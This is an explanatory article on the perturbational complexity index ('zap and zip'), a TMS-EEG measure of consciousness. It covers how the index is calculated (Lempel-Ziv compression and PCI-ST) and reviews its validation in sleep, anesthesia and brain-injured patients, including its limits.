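# Marcello Massimini and the Perturbational Complexity Index ("Zap and Zip")

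## Why Massimini's group perturbs the brain to look for consciousness

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) is a number used to estimate whether a person's brain can support consciousness at the time of the test. It is intended for people who cannot answer questions or follow commands, especially patients with severe brain injuries. An operator holds a magnetic coil against the person's head and sends a brief pulse through the skull into the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Electrodes on the scalp record the electrical activity that follows, and a compression algorithm measures its complexity. The scale runs from zero to one, and a brain that barely reacts scores close to zero.

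Marcello Massimini, a neurologist and professor of physiology at the University of Milan, developed the method with Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist and sleep researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and with neurologists in Liège, Belgium. Tononi also proposed integrated information theory (IIT), which identifies consciousness with a property of a system's causal structure, and the collaboration began as an attempt to test one of the theory's predictions on sleeping people. *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali et al., 2013) later introduced the index to quantify what the earlier experiments had shown.

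The procedure's nickname is "zap and zip". The zap is the magnetic pulse, and the zip is the compression, which uses the kind of algorithm that shrinks image files. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, then president of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, did much to spread the phrase. He may well not have coined it, since *How to Make a Consciousness Meter*, his 2017 article in Scientific American, describes the name as already "known in the trade". His earlier column on the same research, *New Technique Seeks to Measure Consciousness* (2013), came out some months before the index and describes the magnetic pulse but not the compression.

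### The clinical problem

Doctors ordinarily infer consciousness from behavior. They ask a patient to squeeze a hand or move the eyes, and after a severe brain injury they score the responses on a standard scale, the Coma Recovery Scale–Revised. A patient who is awake but shows only reflexes is diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, formerly called the vegetative state. A patient who follows an object with the eyes or sometimes obeys a command, but cannot communicate reliably, is in a minimally conscious state.

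People can be conscious without responding. Someone dreaming in REM sleep is nearly paralyzed and ignores their surroundings, but may describe a vivid scene on waking. Researchers call this disconnected consciousness, and the anesthetic ketamine can also produce it. Patients with locked-in syndrome are fully aware of their surroundings but so paralyzed that they may be able to signal only with vertical eye movements, which an examiner can miss. Brain injury can also destroy hearing, language or the control of movement while leaving a person conscious. In an interview with Cerati, *Italian research that measures invisible consciousness*, Massimini estimated that about one in five unresponsive patients has some hidden consciousness. Koch gives the same proportion and says more than 10,000 people in the United States have unresponsive wakefulness syndrome.

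Before PCI, there were alternatives to the bedside examination, but each had limitations. In one, doctors ask the patient to imagine playing tennis and look for the matching brain activity in a scanner. A patient who succeeds is almost certainly conscious, but the task is demanding. Rosanova, Gosseries and colleagues (2012) point out in *Recovery of cortical effective connectivity and recovery of consciousness in vegetative patients* that minimally conscious and even locked-in patients can fail it, so failure is weak evidence that a patient is unconscious. Another test looks for the brain's late electrical responses to sounds, but these can be absent in conscious people and present in unconscious ones. The bispectral index, which measures depth of anesthesia from the brain's spontaneous rhythms, varies widely between people and between drugs. Massimini's group wanted a test that would work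 on someone who could not hear the doctor, understand a request or move.

### From the character of experience to a magnetic pulse

The group's argument starts from two features of experience. Every experience is unified, so nobody looking at a landscape can choose to be conscious of only the left half. Every experience is also specific, in that it differs from a vast number of others the same person could have had. Tononi argues that whatever in the brain gives rise to experience must have two matching properties, integration and differentiation. Integration is the degree to which parts of the brain affect one another and act as one system. Differentiation is the degree to which those parts respond in different ways, so that the system has many possible states.

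This second step is a postulate. A unified experience does not logically require a unified mechanism, so the postulate has to be judged by its predictions. It predicts that consciousness should fade if the cortex splits into isolated modules, which leaves differentiation without integration, or if every region does the same thing at once, as in a generalized seizure, which leaves integration without differentiation. The idea is older than IIT. *Psychedelics as a treatment for disorders of consciousness* (2019) recounts that Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed a measure in 1994, neural complexity, that was meant to capture both properties.

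Tononi and Massimini (2008) argue in *Why Does Consciousness Fade in Early Sleep?* that recording the brain at rest is not enough to find the two properties, because integration is a matter of cause and effect and spontaneous activity shows only correlation. If the signals of two regions rise and fall together, one may be driving the other, or a third region may be driving both. Neuroscientists call the correlation functional connectivity and the causal influence effective connectivity. To measure effective connectivity, one has to perturb one region and see how others respond.

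Earlier measures of brain activity had also failed to track consciousness reliably. In deep sleep, the cortex's neurons fire at about the same average rate as in quiet wakefulness, and signals from the senses still reach it. Fast "gamma" rhythms, once a favored marker of consciousness, are low in dreamless sleep, but some studies found them equally low in REM sleep, and they can be high under anesthesia. Some measures of coordination between regions even increase when propofol, a common anesthetic, makes people unconscious. Differentiation is hard to measure in a resting recording because random noise and muscle activity also look complex. Repeating the same pulse many times and averaging the recordings removes most of the activity that the pulse did not cause.

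Massimini's group used TMS-EEG, which combines transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) with electroencephalography (EEG). A magnetic pulse passes through the skull and induces a brief current in a patch of cortex. The neurons there fire and excite others, and some 60 electrodes on the scalp record the resulting electrical activity millisecond by millisecond. Because the pulse acts on the cortex directly, it does not have to pass through the eyes, the ears or the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain that filters signals from the senses. But the pulse also makes a click, which the experimenters masked by playing noise through earphones.

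### Sleep, sedation and brain injury

Sleep was the natural place to begin, because the same healthy person loses consciousness every night and can report on it afterwards. Massimini was then a research associate in Wisconsin, according to the university's press release, *Deep sleep short-circuits brain's grid of connectivity* (2005). He and his colleagues recorded six volunteers as they passed from wakefulness into deep non-REM sleep. People woken from this stage early in the night often report nothing. The experimenters sent a pulse to the right premotor cortex, toward the front of the head, about every two seconds. That area has many connections to the rest of the cortex, and they could stimulate it without making the scalp muscles twitch.

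In *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep* (2005), the group reported that a pulse during wakefulness set off a series of waves lasting about 300 milliseconds. The strongest activity moved from under the coil to the opposite hemisphere and to areas several centimeters away. In deep sleep the first wave was twice as large, so a strong initial response was not a sign of consciousness. The activity stayed where the pulse had landed and ended by 150 milliseconds.

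For about two years, how far the response spread looked like a better sign of consciousness. Then the group gave sleepers stronger pulses over the midline of the parietal cortex, toward the back of the head. *Triggering sleep slow waves by transcranial magnetic stimulation* (2007) reported that each pulse produced a single large slow wave that began under the coil and traveled across the cortex. The response spread widely even though the people were deeply asleep. But it was the same kind of wave that sleepers produce spontaneously, and it spread, in Tononi and Massimini's phrase, "like an oil spot", with no region responding in its own way.

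Their tentative explanation accounts for both the local and the global response. In deep sleep, cortical neurons alternate between an "up state", in which they fire, and a "down state", in which they are silent. The more a group of neurons has just fired, the stronger the potassium currents that then silence it, so any activation tends to shut itself off. After a weak pulse, nearby neurons fall silent and block the signal from traveling further. After a strong pulse to a region with connections nearly everywhere, much of the cortex falls silent at once. Both responses prevent the long, varied exchange between areas that follows a pulse in wakefulness.

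These results might have been peculiar to sleep, so in 2010 Fabio Ferrarelli, Massimini and colleagues tested midazolam, a sedative. They stimulated the premotor cortex of six healthy volunteers, gave them the drug until they stopped responding, and stimulated again. The response shrank to the site of the pulse, much as it had in the earlier sleep experiments. A companion experiment on REM sleep the same year matters more for the clinical problem. People in REM sleep are about as unresponsive as people under sedation, but they dream. Rosanova and colleagues report that the cortical response in REM sleep was complex again and resembled the response in wakefulness, so its complexity seemed to track whether people were having experiences rather than whether they were responsive.

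Rosanova and colleagues then took the equipment to the bedsides of 17 patients who had come out of coma. Twelve of them had a single session, after examiners had tested their behavior four times over a week. Five of the twelve were in a vegetative state, five were minimally conscious and two had locked-in syndrome. In four of the vegetative patients the pulse produced a simple wave near the coil, and in the fifth, whose brain had been damaged by lack of oxygen, even the strongest pulses produced nothing. All five minimally conscious patients, like the two locked-in patients, showed a complex response that moved between distant areas.

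The other five patients came from intensive care, and the team followed them over time. At the first session, at least 48 hours after sedation ended, all five were in a vegetative state and had a local response or none. Three recovered, and they already showed the complex response at the second session, soon after the first signs of non-reflex behavior and before they could communicate reliably. The two who did not recover showed no such change a month later. Koch wrote in his 2013 column that the richer response preceded the return of consciousness, but the timing of the sessions can't establish this, because the second took place only after behavior had begun to change. The sample was also small, and the team checked its results against diagnoses based on behavior, which it hoped to avoid relying on.

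The spontaneous EEG of these patients supports the case for perturbing. Its frequency spectrum did not differ systematically between vegetative and minimally conscious patients, although their responses to the pulse plainly did. But a spectrum is a crude summary, and better measures of spontaneous activity may come closer to matching perturbation. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (2025) describes a large-scale computer model of the brain in which the same conditions produce both complex responses and complex spontaneous activity. Its analysis of real recordings, made without a pulse, could also assess consciousness in wakefulness and anesthesia. If that holds up in brain-injured patients, perturbation would be one of several good methods, though a cumbersome one.

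By 2012, the group could usually see the difference between a conscious brain's response and an unconscious one's, but it had no common scale for them. For the 17 patients, it had counted the places on the cortex where the strongest currents appeared, which measures how far activity travels. Casali and colleagues wanted a value that would be low both for a local response and for a global, uniform one. Compression provides this, because a map of activity shrinks to very little if it is mostly empty or if every region repeats the same pattern. They showed the effect in one volunteer, who had a PCI of 0.51 when awake, with a pulse of 90 volts per meter at the cortex. The same pulse in deep sleep gave a local response and a PCI of 0.21. A pulse of 160 volts per meter in deep sleep activated much of the cortex for a few hundred milliseconds, but the PCI was still only 0.23.

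### What the index owes to integrated information theory

IIT measures consciousness with phi, the information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate independently. Researchers can calculate integrated information exhaustively for small artificial networks, but Tononi and Massimini themselves call doing so for a human brain "a daunting proposition". PCI instead measures how far the brain's response to stimulation at one spot, recorded by scalp electrodes, can be compressed, and it does not compare the whole with its parts. Koch, who is sympathetic to IIT, describes the method as a "very crude approximation" of the theory's calculus, and *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* (2021) says only that researchers often motivate the index through IIT.

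Melanie Boly, a Wisconsin neurologist and co-author of the 2013 paper, thinks the index's success still counts in favor of IIT. In *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* (2026), she argues that IIT starts from the properties of experience and works toward what a physical system must be like to have them, and she presents PCI as an example of what this approach has already produced. The history partly supports her. At a time when firing rates and gamma rhythms had failed as explanations, the 2005 team set out to test a prediction that effective connectivity would break down in sleep, and found that it did.

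The prediction was loose, though. As Tononi and Massimini stated it in 2008, when both sleep results were in, loss of consciousness should go with less integration, less differentiation, or both. Only a far-reaching and varied response in a dreamless sleeper would have contradicted it. Such a response would also count against IIT's best-known rival, the global neuronal workspace theory of Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and others. On that theory, as *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* (2024) summarizes it, specialized processors work unconsciously until a network of long-distance connections broadcasts information across the brain. If a signal dies out within a centimeter or two, the cortex cannot broadcast anything, and if every region falls silent together, it has no particular content to broadcast. A workspace theorist can therefore accept the results of every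 experiment from 2005 to 2012 without giving up any part of the theory. Rosanova and colleagues cited Dehaene's work alongside Tononi's when they explained why rapid causal interaction between specialized areas should matter.

The theories do disagree about location, with IIT placing consciousness mainly toward the back of the cortex and workspace theorists giving the prefrontal cortex, at the front, a central role. PCI cannot settle this because it gives a single number for the whole cortical response. The Cogitate Consortium, which tested the two theories against each other, published more direct evidence in 2025, and its results challenged parts of both. Boly interprets them as showing that activity in the prefrontal cortex is not necessary for conscious content. But the consortium did not find the synchrony between areas at the back of the brain that IIT had predicted. Boly calls that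 result inconclusive because only 12 electrodes recorded from the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

Casali and colleagues made a weaker claim for their index than Boly does. They wrote that its "apparent usefulness" supports a link between consciousness and complexity, meaning the information in causal interactions spread across the brain. That link is part of IIT and of several competing theories.

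## How the index is calculated, from the 2013 version to PCI-ST

To measure the complexity of a cortical response, Casali and colleagues average the brain's reaction to about 150 to 200 identical pulses delivered to the same spot. A navigation system uses a magnetic resonance image of the brain to show the operator where the coil is aimed, and it estimates the electric field there, which ranged from 80 to 160 volts per meter in the 2013 study. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues repeated the procedure with patients in Moscow for *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients Using the Perturbational Complexity Index* (2020). They left 2 to 2.3 seconds between pulses, so 200 pulses would take about seven minutes. The whole examination, including fitting the electrodes and recording the brain at rest, took two and a half to three hours.

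### From the recording to a grid of ones and zeros

An analyst first discards pulses and electrodes with obvious interference and removes traces of eye movements and muscle activity. Software then averages the remaining recordings to isolate the activity the pulses caused.

The software then estimates where in the cortex the signal came from. Each electrode picks up currents from many places at once, and the skull blurs the signal. The software therefore has to work backward from 60 voltages to the currents at more than a thousand points, called sources. Many patterns of current would produce the same voltages on the scalp. The 2013 method models the head as three nested spheres and favors the pattern with the least total current, after some weighting.

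A statistical test then separates the response from the background. The software resamples the activity recorded before the pulses to estimate how strong the currents become by chance, and sets a threshold for each source. It fills in a grid with one row per source and one column per moment, covering roughly the first 300 milliseconds after the pulse. A cell contains a 1 if the current at that source and moment exceeds the threshold, and a 0 otherwise. It also sorts the rows by total activity, which puts the silent sources together.

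The grid records every current above the threshold as 1, regardless of its size, so a response does not score high merely because it is strong.

### Counting the patterns

The compression step uses a measure that the computer scientists Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. The software treats the grid as one long string of digits and reads it from left to right. At each point it copies as many digits as it can from earlier in the string. When it can copy no further, it adds the next digit, counts the copied digits plus the new one as one pattern, and starts again. A copy may overlap the digits it produces, so "01" is enough to generate "010101" and longer repeats. The Lempel-Ziv complexity is the number of patterns needed to reach the end of the string.

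A long string needs more patterns than a short one, so Casali and colleagues normalize the count:

PCI = c log₂(L) / (L H)

Here c is the number of patterns, L is the length of the string and H is its source entropy:

H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

In the second formula, p is the share of ones. H is 1 when ones and zeros are equally common and approaches 0 when nearly all the digits are the same.

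Two strings of 16 digits show how this works. The first is 0101010101010101. It has three patterns: the opening 0, the 1 after it, and the remaining 14 digits, which repeat what came before. Half of the digits are ones, so H is 1. Since log₂(16) is 4, the normalized value is 3 × 4 / (16 × 1) = 0.75.

The second string, 0001101001000101, is less regular and has six patterns: 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000 and 101. Six of its 16 digits are ones, so H is about 0.954. The normalized value is 6 × 4 / (16 × 0.954), or about 1.57.

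The first value is high for such a monotonous string, and the second exceeds the scale's intended maximum of one. Both problems arise because the normalization holds only for long sequences. The number of patterns in a random sequence approaches L H / log₂(L) as the sequence grows, but short sequences can need more. *Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes of a symbolic sequence and their estimation* (2026) shows pattern counts starting above the corresponding curve and falling below it as the strings get longer. *On the non-randomness of maximum Lempel Ziv complexity sequences of finite size* (2013) proposes a different normalization, based on the most complex sequence of the same length.

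The problem is much smaller for PCI because the grid contains over 100,000 digits. If the alternating string continued to 100,000 digits, it would still have only three patterns, and its normalized value would fall from 0.75 to about 0.0005.

Dividing by H makes the index depend less on the amount of significant activity and more on how it is arranged. *Interpreting non-random signatures in biomedical signals with Lempel-Ziv complexity* points out that the simpler normalization, without H, assumes an entropy of 1, which for a binary string means equal numbers of ones and zeros. But most cells in a TMS-EEG grid may be zeros, and a string with few ones needs fewer patterns even if those ones fall at random.

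### Why local and uniform responses both score low

Because of this correction, a mostly empty grid does not score low just because it has few ones. Suppose a grid covers 1,000 sources and 100 moments in time, and 2,500 of its 100,000 cells contain a 1. If the ones were scattered at random, describing the grid would take roughly 1,000 patterns, and it would score close to 1. If they came from 50 neighboring rows active for the same 50 moments, a few patterns would describe the whole grid, and it would score close to zero. A local response scores low because its few ones lie together and the rest of the grid is all zeros.

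If all 1,000 sources switch on together for 50 moments and then switch off, half the grid is ones. A random arrangement of those ones would need about 6,000 patterns, but a handful is again enough here because every row is a copy of the first. This is the extreme case of a global, uniform response, and it too scores close to zero. In real responses, the sources don't switch on and off in perfect unison, which is presumably why the sleeping volunteer scored 0.21 and 0.23 rather than close to zero.

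A high score requires many sources to be active at different times, in combinations that earlier parts of the string do not predict. Such a response takes time to develop. When Casali and colleagues calculated the index cumulatively, it grew at similar rates in all conditions just after the pulse. After about 100 milliseconds, it kept growing substantially in wakefulness but leveled off in deep sleep and anesthesia.

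### PCI-ST: counting transitions instead of compressing

The 2013 method is cumbersome because it needs many electrodes and a model of the cortical sources. It is also hard to apply to electrodes inside the brain, which cover only scattered places. In *A fast and general method to empirically estimate the complexity of brain responses* (2019), Comolatti, Pigorini and colleagues, including Casali and Massimini, introduced an alternative called PCI-ST, where ST stands for "state transitions". They noticed that each row of the old grid records a source switching between two states, responding and not responding, so they counted the switches directly in the recorded signals.

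Applying the old threshold to the scalp recordings worked less well. Signals from different parts of the brain mix as they pass through the skull, and fast waves often ride on top of larger, slower ones. A fixed threshold can miss the fast waves if the slow wave keeps the signal above it.

PCI-ST avoids this in three steps. It first reduces the averaged recordings to principal components. Neighboring electrodes record much the same thing, so a few underlying signals, combined in different proportions, can reproduce nearly all of the 60 recordings. The software keeps enough components to account for at least 99% of the strength of the response, then drops any that barely stand out from the background. A response needs several components only if it differs from place to place, since one component can reproduce recordings that all rise and fall together.

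The second step measures how much each component changes over time. The software compares the voltage at every moment with the voltage at every other moment and labels each pair as near or far, depending on whether the difference exceeds a threshold. Each change from near to far, or back, is a state transition. It counts the transitions separately before and after the pulse, tries many thresholds and keeps the one at which the response exceeds the baseline by the most. For component n, the result is

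ΔNSTₙ = T × [NSTₙ(response) − k × NSTₙ(baseline)]

where NST is the average number of state transitions, T is the number of time samples in the response and k sets how heavily the baseline counts. Because the software chooses a threshold for each component, it can detect small, fast waves as well as large ones.

The last step adds up the ΔNST values of all the components, which is the same as multiplying the number of components by their average ΔNST. PCI-ST is therefore high when a response has many independent parts and each part changes often. It is low for a slow wave that sweeps uniformly across the cortex, because the wave has few components and each rises and falls only once or twice.

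PCI-ST and the 2013 index measure slightly different things. The string 0101010101010101 switches 15 times and the irregular string nine, so a plain count of transitions would rank the regular string higher, the opposite of Lempel-Ziv complexity. This matters less for the response to a single pulse, which usually dies away before a regular rhythm can repeat many times, but PCI-ST still needs its own validation.

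Unlike the 2013 index, PCI-ST can exceed 1, and its value grows with the length of the response. In healthy people it averaged 47.9 during wakefulness and 14.2 during deep sleep and anesthesia. The 2013 cutoff of 0.31 therefore does not apply to PCI-ST, and Comolatti and colleagues derived a new one from healthy volunteers.

### How PCI-ST performed

Comolatti and colleagues tested the new index on 382 TMS-EEG sessions from 108 healthy people. They measured how well it separated conscious from unconscious sessions by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen conscious session scores higher than a randomly chosen unconscious one. The area was 0.998 for PCI-ST and 0.995 for the 2013 index. Although both indices separated the sessions almost perfectly, the correlation between them was 0.82, so they can differ on how complex a particular response is.

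The two versions also classified brain-injured patients similarly. PCI-ST put 45 of 49 minimally conscious patients above its cutoff, and 44 when the team used only 19 of the electrodes, as in a standard clinical EEG. With eight electrodes, the proportion fell to 84%. Among 43 patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, PCI-ST found high complexity in all nine whom the 2013 index had rated high, but also in four others. This was not an independent test, since the healthy volunteers and 95 of the 108 patients came from the group's earlier studies.

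Calculating PCI-ST took 0.7 seconds per session on average, compared with 270 seconds for the 2013 version. For a clinic, the smaller number of electrodes may matter more than the speed, because the examination can take up to three hours and an analyst still has to clean the recordings before either calculation.

More importantly, the team could now apply the index to recordings from inside the skull. Nine patients with severe epilepsy had electrodes implanted in their brains so that surgeons could find where their seizures began. The team sent brief electrical pulses between neighboring contacts on an electrode and recorded the responses at an average of 69 other contacts. They excluded contacts in the area where seizures started and any stimulation that caused a twitch or a sensation. They stimulated 42 sites, each once in wakefulness and once in deep sleep.

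PCI-ST was lower in sleep at every one of the 42 sites, by 47.2% on average. In wakefulness a pulse set off repeated waves lasting up to 600 milliseconds, while in sleep it produced a single large slow wave, much as TMS does. Electrical pulses inside the brain make no click and do not touch the scalp, so the drop in complexity during sleep reflects a change in how cortical areas interact, not sensory responses to the stimulation. But the values varied widely between sites in the same patient, and each patient had electrodes in different places, so the results do not establish a cutoff for intracranial recordings.

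Researchers have also adapted PCI to animals. *Thermodynamics of consciousness* mentions a version for recordings of small groups of neurons firing. Comolatti and colleagues published their code, and EBRAINS, a European platform for brain research, offers tools for both indices. Its notebook for the older index, *Lempel Ziv Perturbational Complexity Index*, still requires users to estimate the cortical sources beforehand.

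### When the pulse evokes no response

If no current exceeds the threshold, the grid contains only zeros and H is zero, so the formula divides by zero and PCI is undefined. A nearly empty grid is riskier because pure noise could get a high score. The statistical test marks about 1% of cells as significant by chance, these randomly scattered 1s are hard to compress, and the formula then divides by a very small H.

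Sinitsyn and colleagues guard against this by setting PCI to 0 whenever H is 0.08 or less, which is almost exactly the entropy of a grid with 1% ones. *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* describes the same check. The rule prevents falsely high scores, but a PCI of 0 then means that the test found no significant response whose complexity it could measure. The cortex may no longer be able to respond, the coil may have been over damaged tissue, or the pulse may have been too weak. Casali and colleagues warn that PCI may be inaccurate over damaged cortex, and they use brain scans to steer the coil away from visible lesions.

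### Where the coil is and who cleans the data

In healthy, awake people, Casali and colleagues found that PCI was not significantly affected by the strength of the pulse or by which of five cortical areas they stimulated. That result concerns averages, so one person's score could still depend on the site. In *Assessing the Intra- and Inter-Subject Reliability of the Perturbational Complexity Index (PCI)*, Caulfield, Savoca and colleagues (2020) examined this by testing nine healthy adults three times within a week, at the same three sites on each visit. They calculated the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when scores vary much more between people than across each person's repeated measurements.

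| What the team compared | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Parietal site, across three visits | 0.927 |
| Motor site, across three visits | 0.857 |
| Premotor site, across three visits | 0.737 |
| The three sites, within one visit | 0.480 |

Repeated PCI measurements at one site agree well, especially over the parietal cortex, but measurements at different sites in the same person agree only moderately. Caulfield and colleagues, including Massimini, recommend stimulating at least two sites, preferably the parietal and motor areas. The study included nine people, too few for precise estimates. All were awake and healthy, so the study shows how consistently PCI ranks conscious people. It can't show how often a patient near the cutoff would change category on a second visit, which doctors would most want to know.

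When testing patients, researchers usually stimulate several sites and keep the highest score. Comolatti and colleagues compare this with the bedside examination, in which a patient's best performance determines the diagnosis. This is reasonable because one badly placed pulse should not count against a patient. But each additional site increases the chance that a score will exceed the cutoff by luck, and the number of sites varies between patients. Sinitsyn and colleagues had hoped to stimulate the frontal and parietal cortex on both sides. Because of lesions, fatigue and restlessness, they managed three sites in two patients, two in ten and only one in the other twelve. They acknowledge that some of their scores may be too low as a result.

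The score also depends on how researchers clean the recording. In *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses*, a trained analyst chose by eye which pulses and electrodes to reject, and then which components of the signal looked like blinks or muscle activity. Removing too little leaves interference in the response, and removing too much can discard brain activity. The choice of filter can also matter. Sinitsyn and colleagues removed frequencies below 1 hertz, while Comolatti and colleagues kept everything down to 0.1 hertz, which preserves more of the slow waves typical of sleep. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a review by an international group of experts, reports that PCI-ST performed best in patients when researchers used only the 9 to 12 hertz band.

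The best safeguard so far is to keep the analysts from knowing the diagnosis. Neither analyst in the Moscow study knew the diagnoses, and they used the same equipment and cutoff as the earlier research. But one of them, Silvia Casarotto, belonged to the Milan group, so the study did not test whether an independent laboratory would clean the same recordings in the same way and get the same scores.

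## What the tests on sleepers, anesthetized volunteers and patients found

Casali and colleagues calculated PCI from 208 TMS-EEG sessions with 52 people: 32 healthy volunteers and 20 patients with severe brain injuries. Healthy volunteers scored at least 0.44 when fully awake and no more than 0.31 in deep sleep or when unconscious from an anesthetic.

| Condition in the 2013 study | People | Range of PCI |
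|---|---|---|
| Awake and healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Deep non-REM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam, unconscious | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Propofol, unconscious | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Xenon, unconscious | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Propofol, lightly sedated | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| REM sleep | 1 | 0.46 |
| Unresponsive wakefulness syndrome | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Recovered from minimally conscious state, able to communicate | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
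| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

The three anesthetics work in different ways, but all lowered PCI about as much as deep sleep did. Under light propofol sedation, when volunteers reacted only to a loud call of their name or a gentle shake, scores were between the waking and unconscious ranges. The REM sleep result comes from one person, who reported a dream on waking.

PCI separated every minimally conscious patient from every unresponsive one, but the gap between the two groups was only 0.01, and Casali and colleagues described the study as "hypothesis-generating". They knew each person's condition when they ran the tests. Twelve of the 20 patients came from the earlier bedside study by Rosanova and colleagues, so the team already knew that these patients' responses differed. Casali and colleagues asked for a larger, independent group of patients, and for tests on people who were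 unresponsive but known to be conscious.

### Ketamine and the cutoff of 0.31

Ketamine made such a test possible, because people under it often dream while they appear unconscious. *Consciousness and complexity during unresponsiveness induced by propofol, xenon, and ketamine* (Sarasso, Boly and colleagues, 2015) compared the three anesthetics in 18 healthy volunteers. Volunteers given propofol or xenon had low PCI under the drug and reported no experience afterwards. Those given ketamine had high PCI and described long, vivid dreams unrelated to their surroundings.

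*Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* reanalyzes data from 15 of these volunteers, each tested awake and under one drug. PCI correctly classified every recording by whether the person reported an experience, but only 87% by whether an anesthetic was present, so it followed the reports more closely than the anesthesia. However, everyone who dreamed under anesthesia had received ketamine, and everyone who reported nothing had received one of the other drugs. Ketamine might keep cortical responses complex for reasons unrelated to dreaming. Comparing dreamers and non-dreamers under the same drug would be more convincing.

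Doctors also need a cutoff set without using the patients whose consciousness is in doubt. Casarotto and colleagues derived one in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016), using 150 healthy volunteers and brain-injured people who could communicate. The cutoff depends on these people's reports, given at the time or afterwards, of whether they had been conscious. A value of 0.31 separated all the conscious conditions, including dreaming and ketamine anesthesia, from all the unconscious ones. This perfect result is a best case, since the team chose the cutoff to fit the same 150 people.

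Of 38 minimally conscious patients, 36 (94.7%) scored above the PCI cutoff. The other two had shown no behavior that suggested they understood language. With a group of this size, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 99%.

In Moscow, Sinitsyn and colleagues applied the same cutoff to 24 new patients. It detected 11 of the 12 who were minimally conscious, and the one it missed scored 0.27 after stimulation at a single site. Across the two studies, PCI detected 47 of 50 such patients, which is good evidence that it rarely misses a patient who shows some sign of consciousness, at least when experienced teams do the testing. The studies can't measure the false-positive rate among unresponsive patients, because nobody knows which of them were conscious.

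### Unresponsive patients with high scores

Of the 43 unresponsive patients whom Casarotto and colleagues tested, nine scored above the cutoff, 21 had a low-complexity response and 13 had no measurable response. In Moscow, four of 11 unresponsive patients scored clearly above the cutoff, with values from 0.45 to 0.56. Their scores on the Coma Recovery Scale were no better than those of the other seven, so a bedside examination would not have identified them.

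Sinitsyn and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that these patients have a capacity for consciousness that their behavior does not show. This is reasonable, because high PCI values have always accompanied consciousness in people who can report their experience. But it extends a rule from people with largely working brains to people with severe and varied injuries. In some of these patients, parts of the cortex might have recovered the ability to interact in complex ways without producing experience.

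Later recovery offers some evidence. Six of eight high-scoring patients in the 2016 study went on to reach at least a minimally conscious state. In Moscow, Sinitsyn and colleagues had six-month outcomes for three high-scoring patients, one of whom reached at least that state. She was a 24-year-old woman, tested 22 months after her injury, whose resting EEG was only mildly abnormal. The two who did not improve had scored 0.56 and 0.45. Chance could easily explain the difference between the studies, as well as an apparently good recovery rate in either one. The Moscow team had no outcomes for its seven low-scoring unresponsive patients, so it could not check whether high scorers did better.

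Outcomes also bear more directly on prognosis than on diagnosis, because a patient who recovers may have been unconscious on the day of the test, and one who never recovers may have been conscious throughout but unable to move or understand speech. In 2013, Casali and colleagues proposed a more direct check, measuring PCI in patients who seem unresponsive at the bedside but whose brain activity shows that they follow spoken instructions.

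A low score can reflect different states of the cortex. *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain* (2018) reports that in most unresponsive patients the cortex reacts strongly to the pulse at first but does not develop a complex response. The neurons fall silent soon after they fire, as in deep sleep, even though the patient's eyes are open. In these patients the cortex may be partly intact but stuck in a state that treatment could perhaps reverse. Severe oxygen deprivation can instead leave a cortex that does not respond at all.

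### Lesions, dementia and psychedelics

In *Local sleep-like cortical reactivity in the awake brain after focal injury* (2020), Sarasso, D'Ambrosio and colleagues found the same silencing in awake patients, in the tissue surrounding focal brain lesions, and concluded that it can disrupt activity across a network. A pulse aimed at such tissue can therefore give a conscious patient a low score.

This is the main reason to stimulate several sites and keep the highest score. The theory behind PCI requires a set of cortical areas that interact in a complex way, but not every area has to belong to it. A pulse to healthy tissue may reach the set when a pulse near the lesion does not. Under this rule, though, a low score is much weaker evidence than a high one, especially if it comes from a single site.

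Alzheimer's disease affects much of the cortex. Hagan, Buss and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alzheimer's disease with the TMS-EEG perturbation complexity index*, measured PCI-ST in 28 people with the disease and 27 healthy people, all of them awake and conscious. PCI-ST averaged 20.1 in the patients and 28.2 in the controls, and was lower in the patients at both the motor and the parietal site. Hagan and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects damage to conscious processes such as attention and working memory, since early Alzheimer's disease largely spares unconscious processes such as habits and motor skills.

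They present this as speculation, and their PCI-ST values also call for caution because even their healthy controls averaged far less than the 47.9 that Comolatti and colleagues had found in healthy, awake people. Differences in age, stimulation sites and signal processing could all contribute to such a gap. Until researchers know how much each one matters, a clinic can't safely apply a PCI-ST cutoff from another laboratory.

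PCI-ST also seems to be low in some stroke patients before they become delirious. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* describes a study of 33 people tested soon after a stroke, 14 of whom developed delirium, a state of confusion and fluctuating attention. A randomly chosen patient who developed delirium would have had a lower score than one who did not about 94% of the time. The review also reports similar, unpublished results from another 34 patients. PCI-ST could therefore help predict delirium, but these results are another sign that the index can vary with brain health in people who have not lost consciousness.

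Psychedelics can greatly change people's experience without making them unconscious. In *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* (2023), 22 volunteers took psilocybin and a placebo two weeks apart, without knowing which was which. Psilocybin raised their ratings on ten of 11 scales, including vivid imagery, bliss, disembodiment and a sense of unity. Neither PCI nor PCI-ST changed significantly at any of the three cortical areas stimulated.

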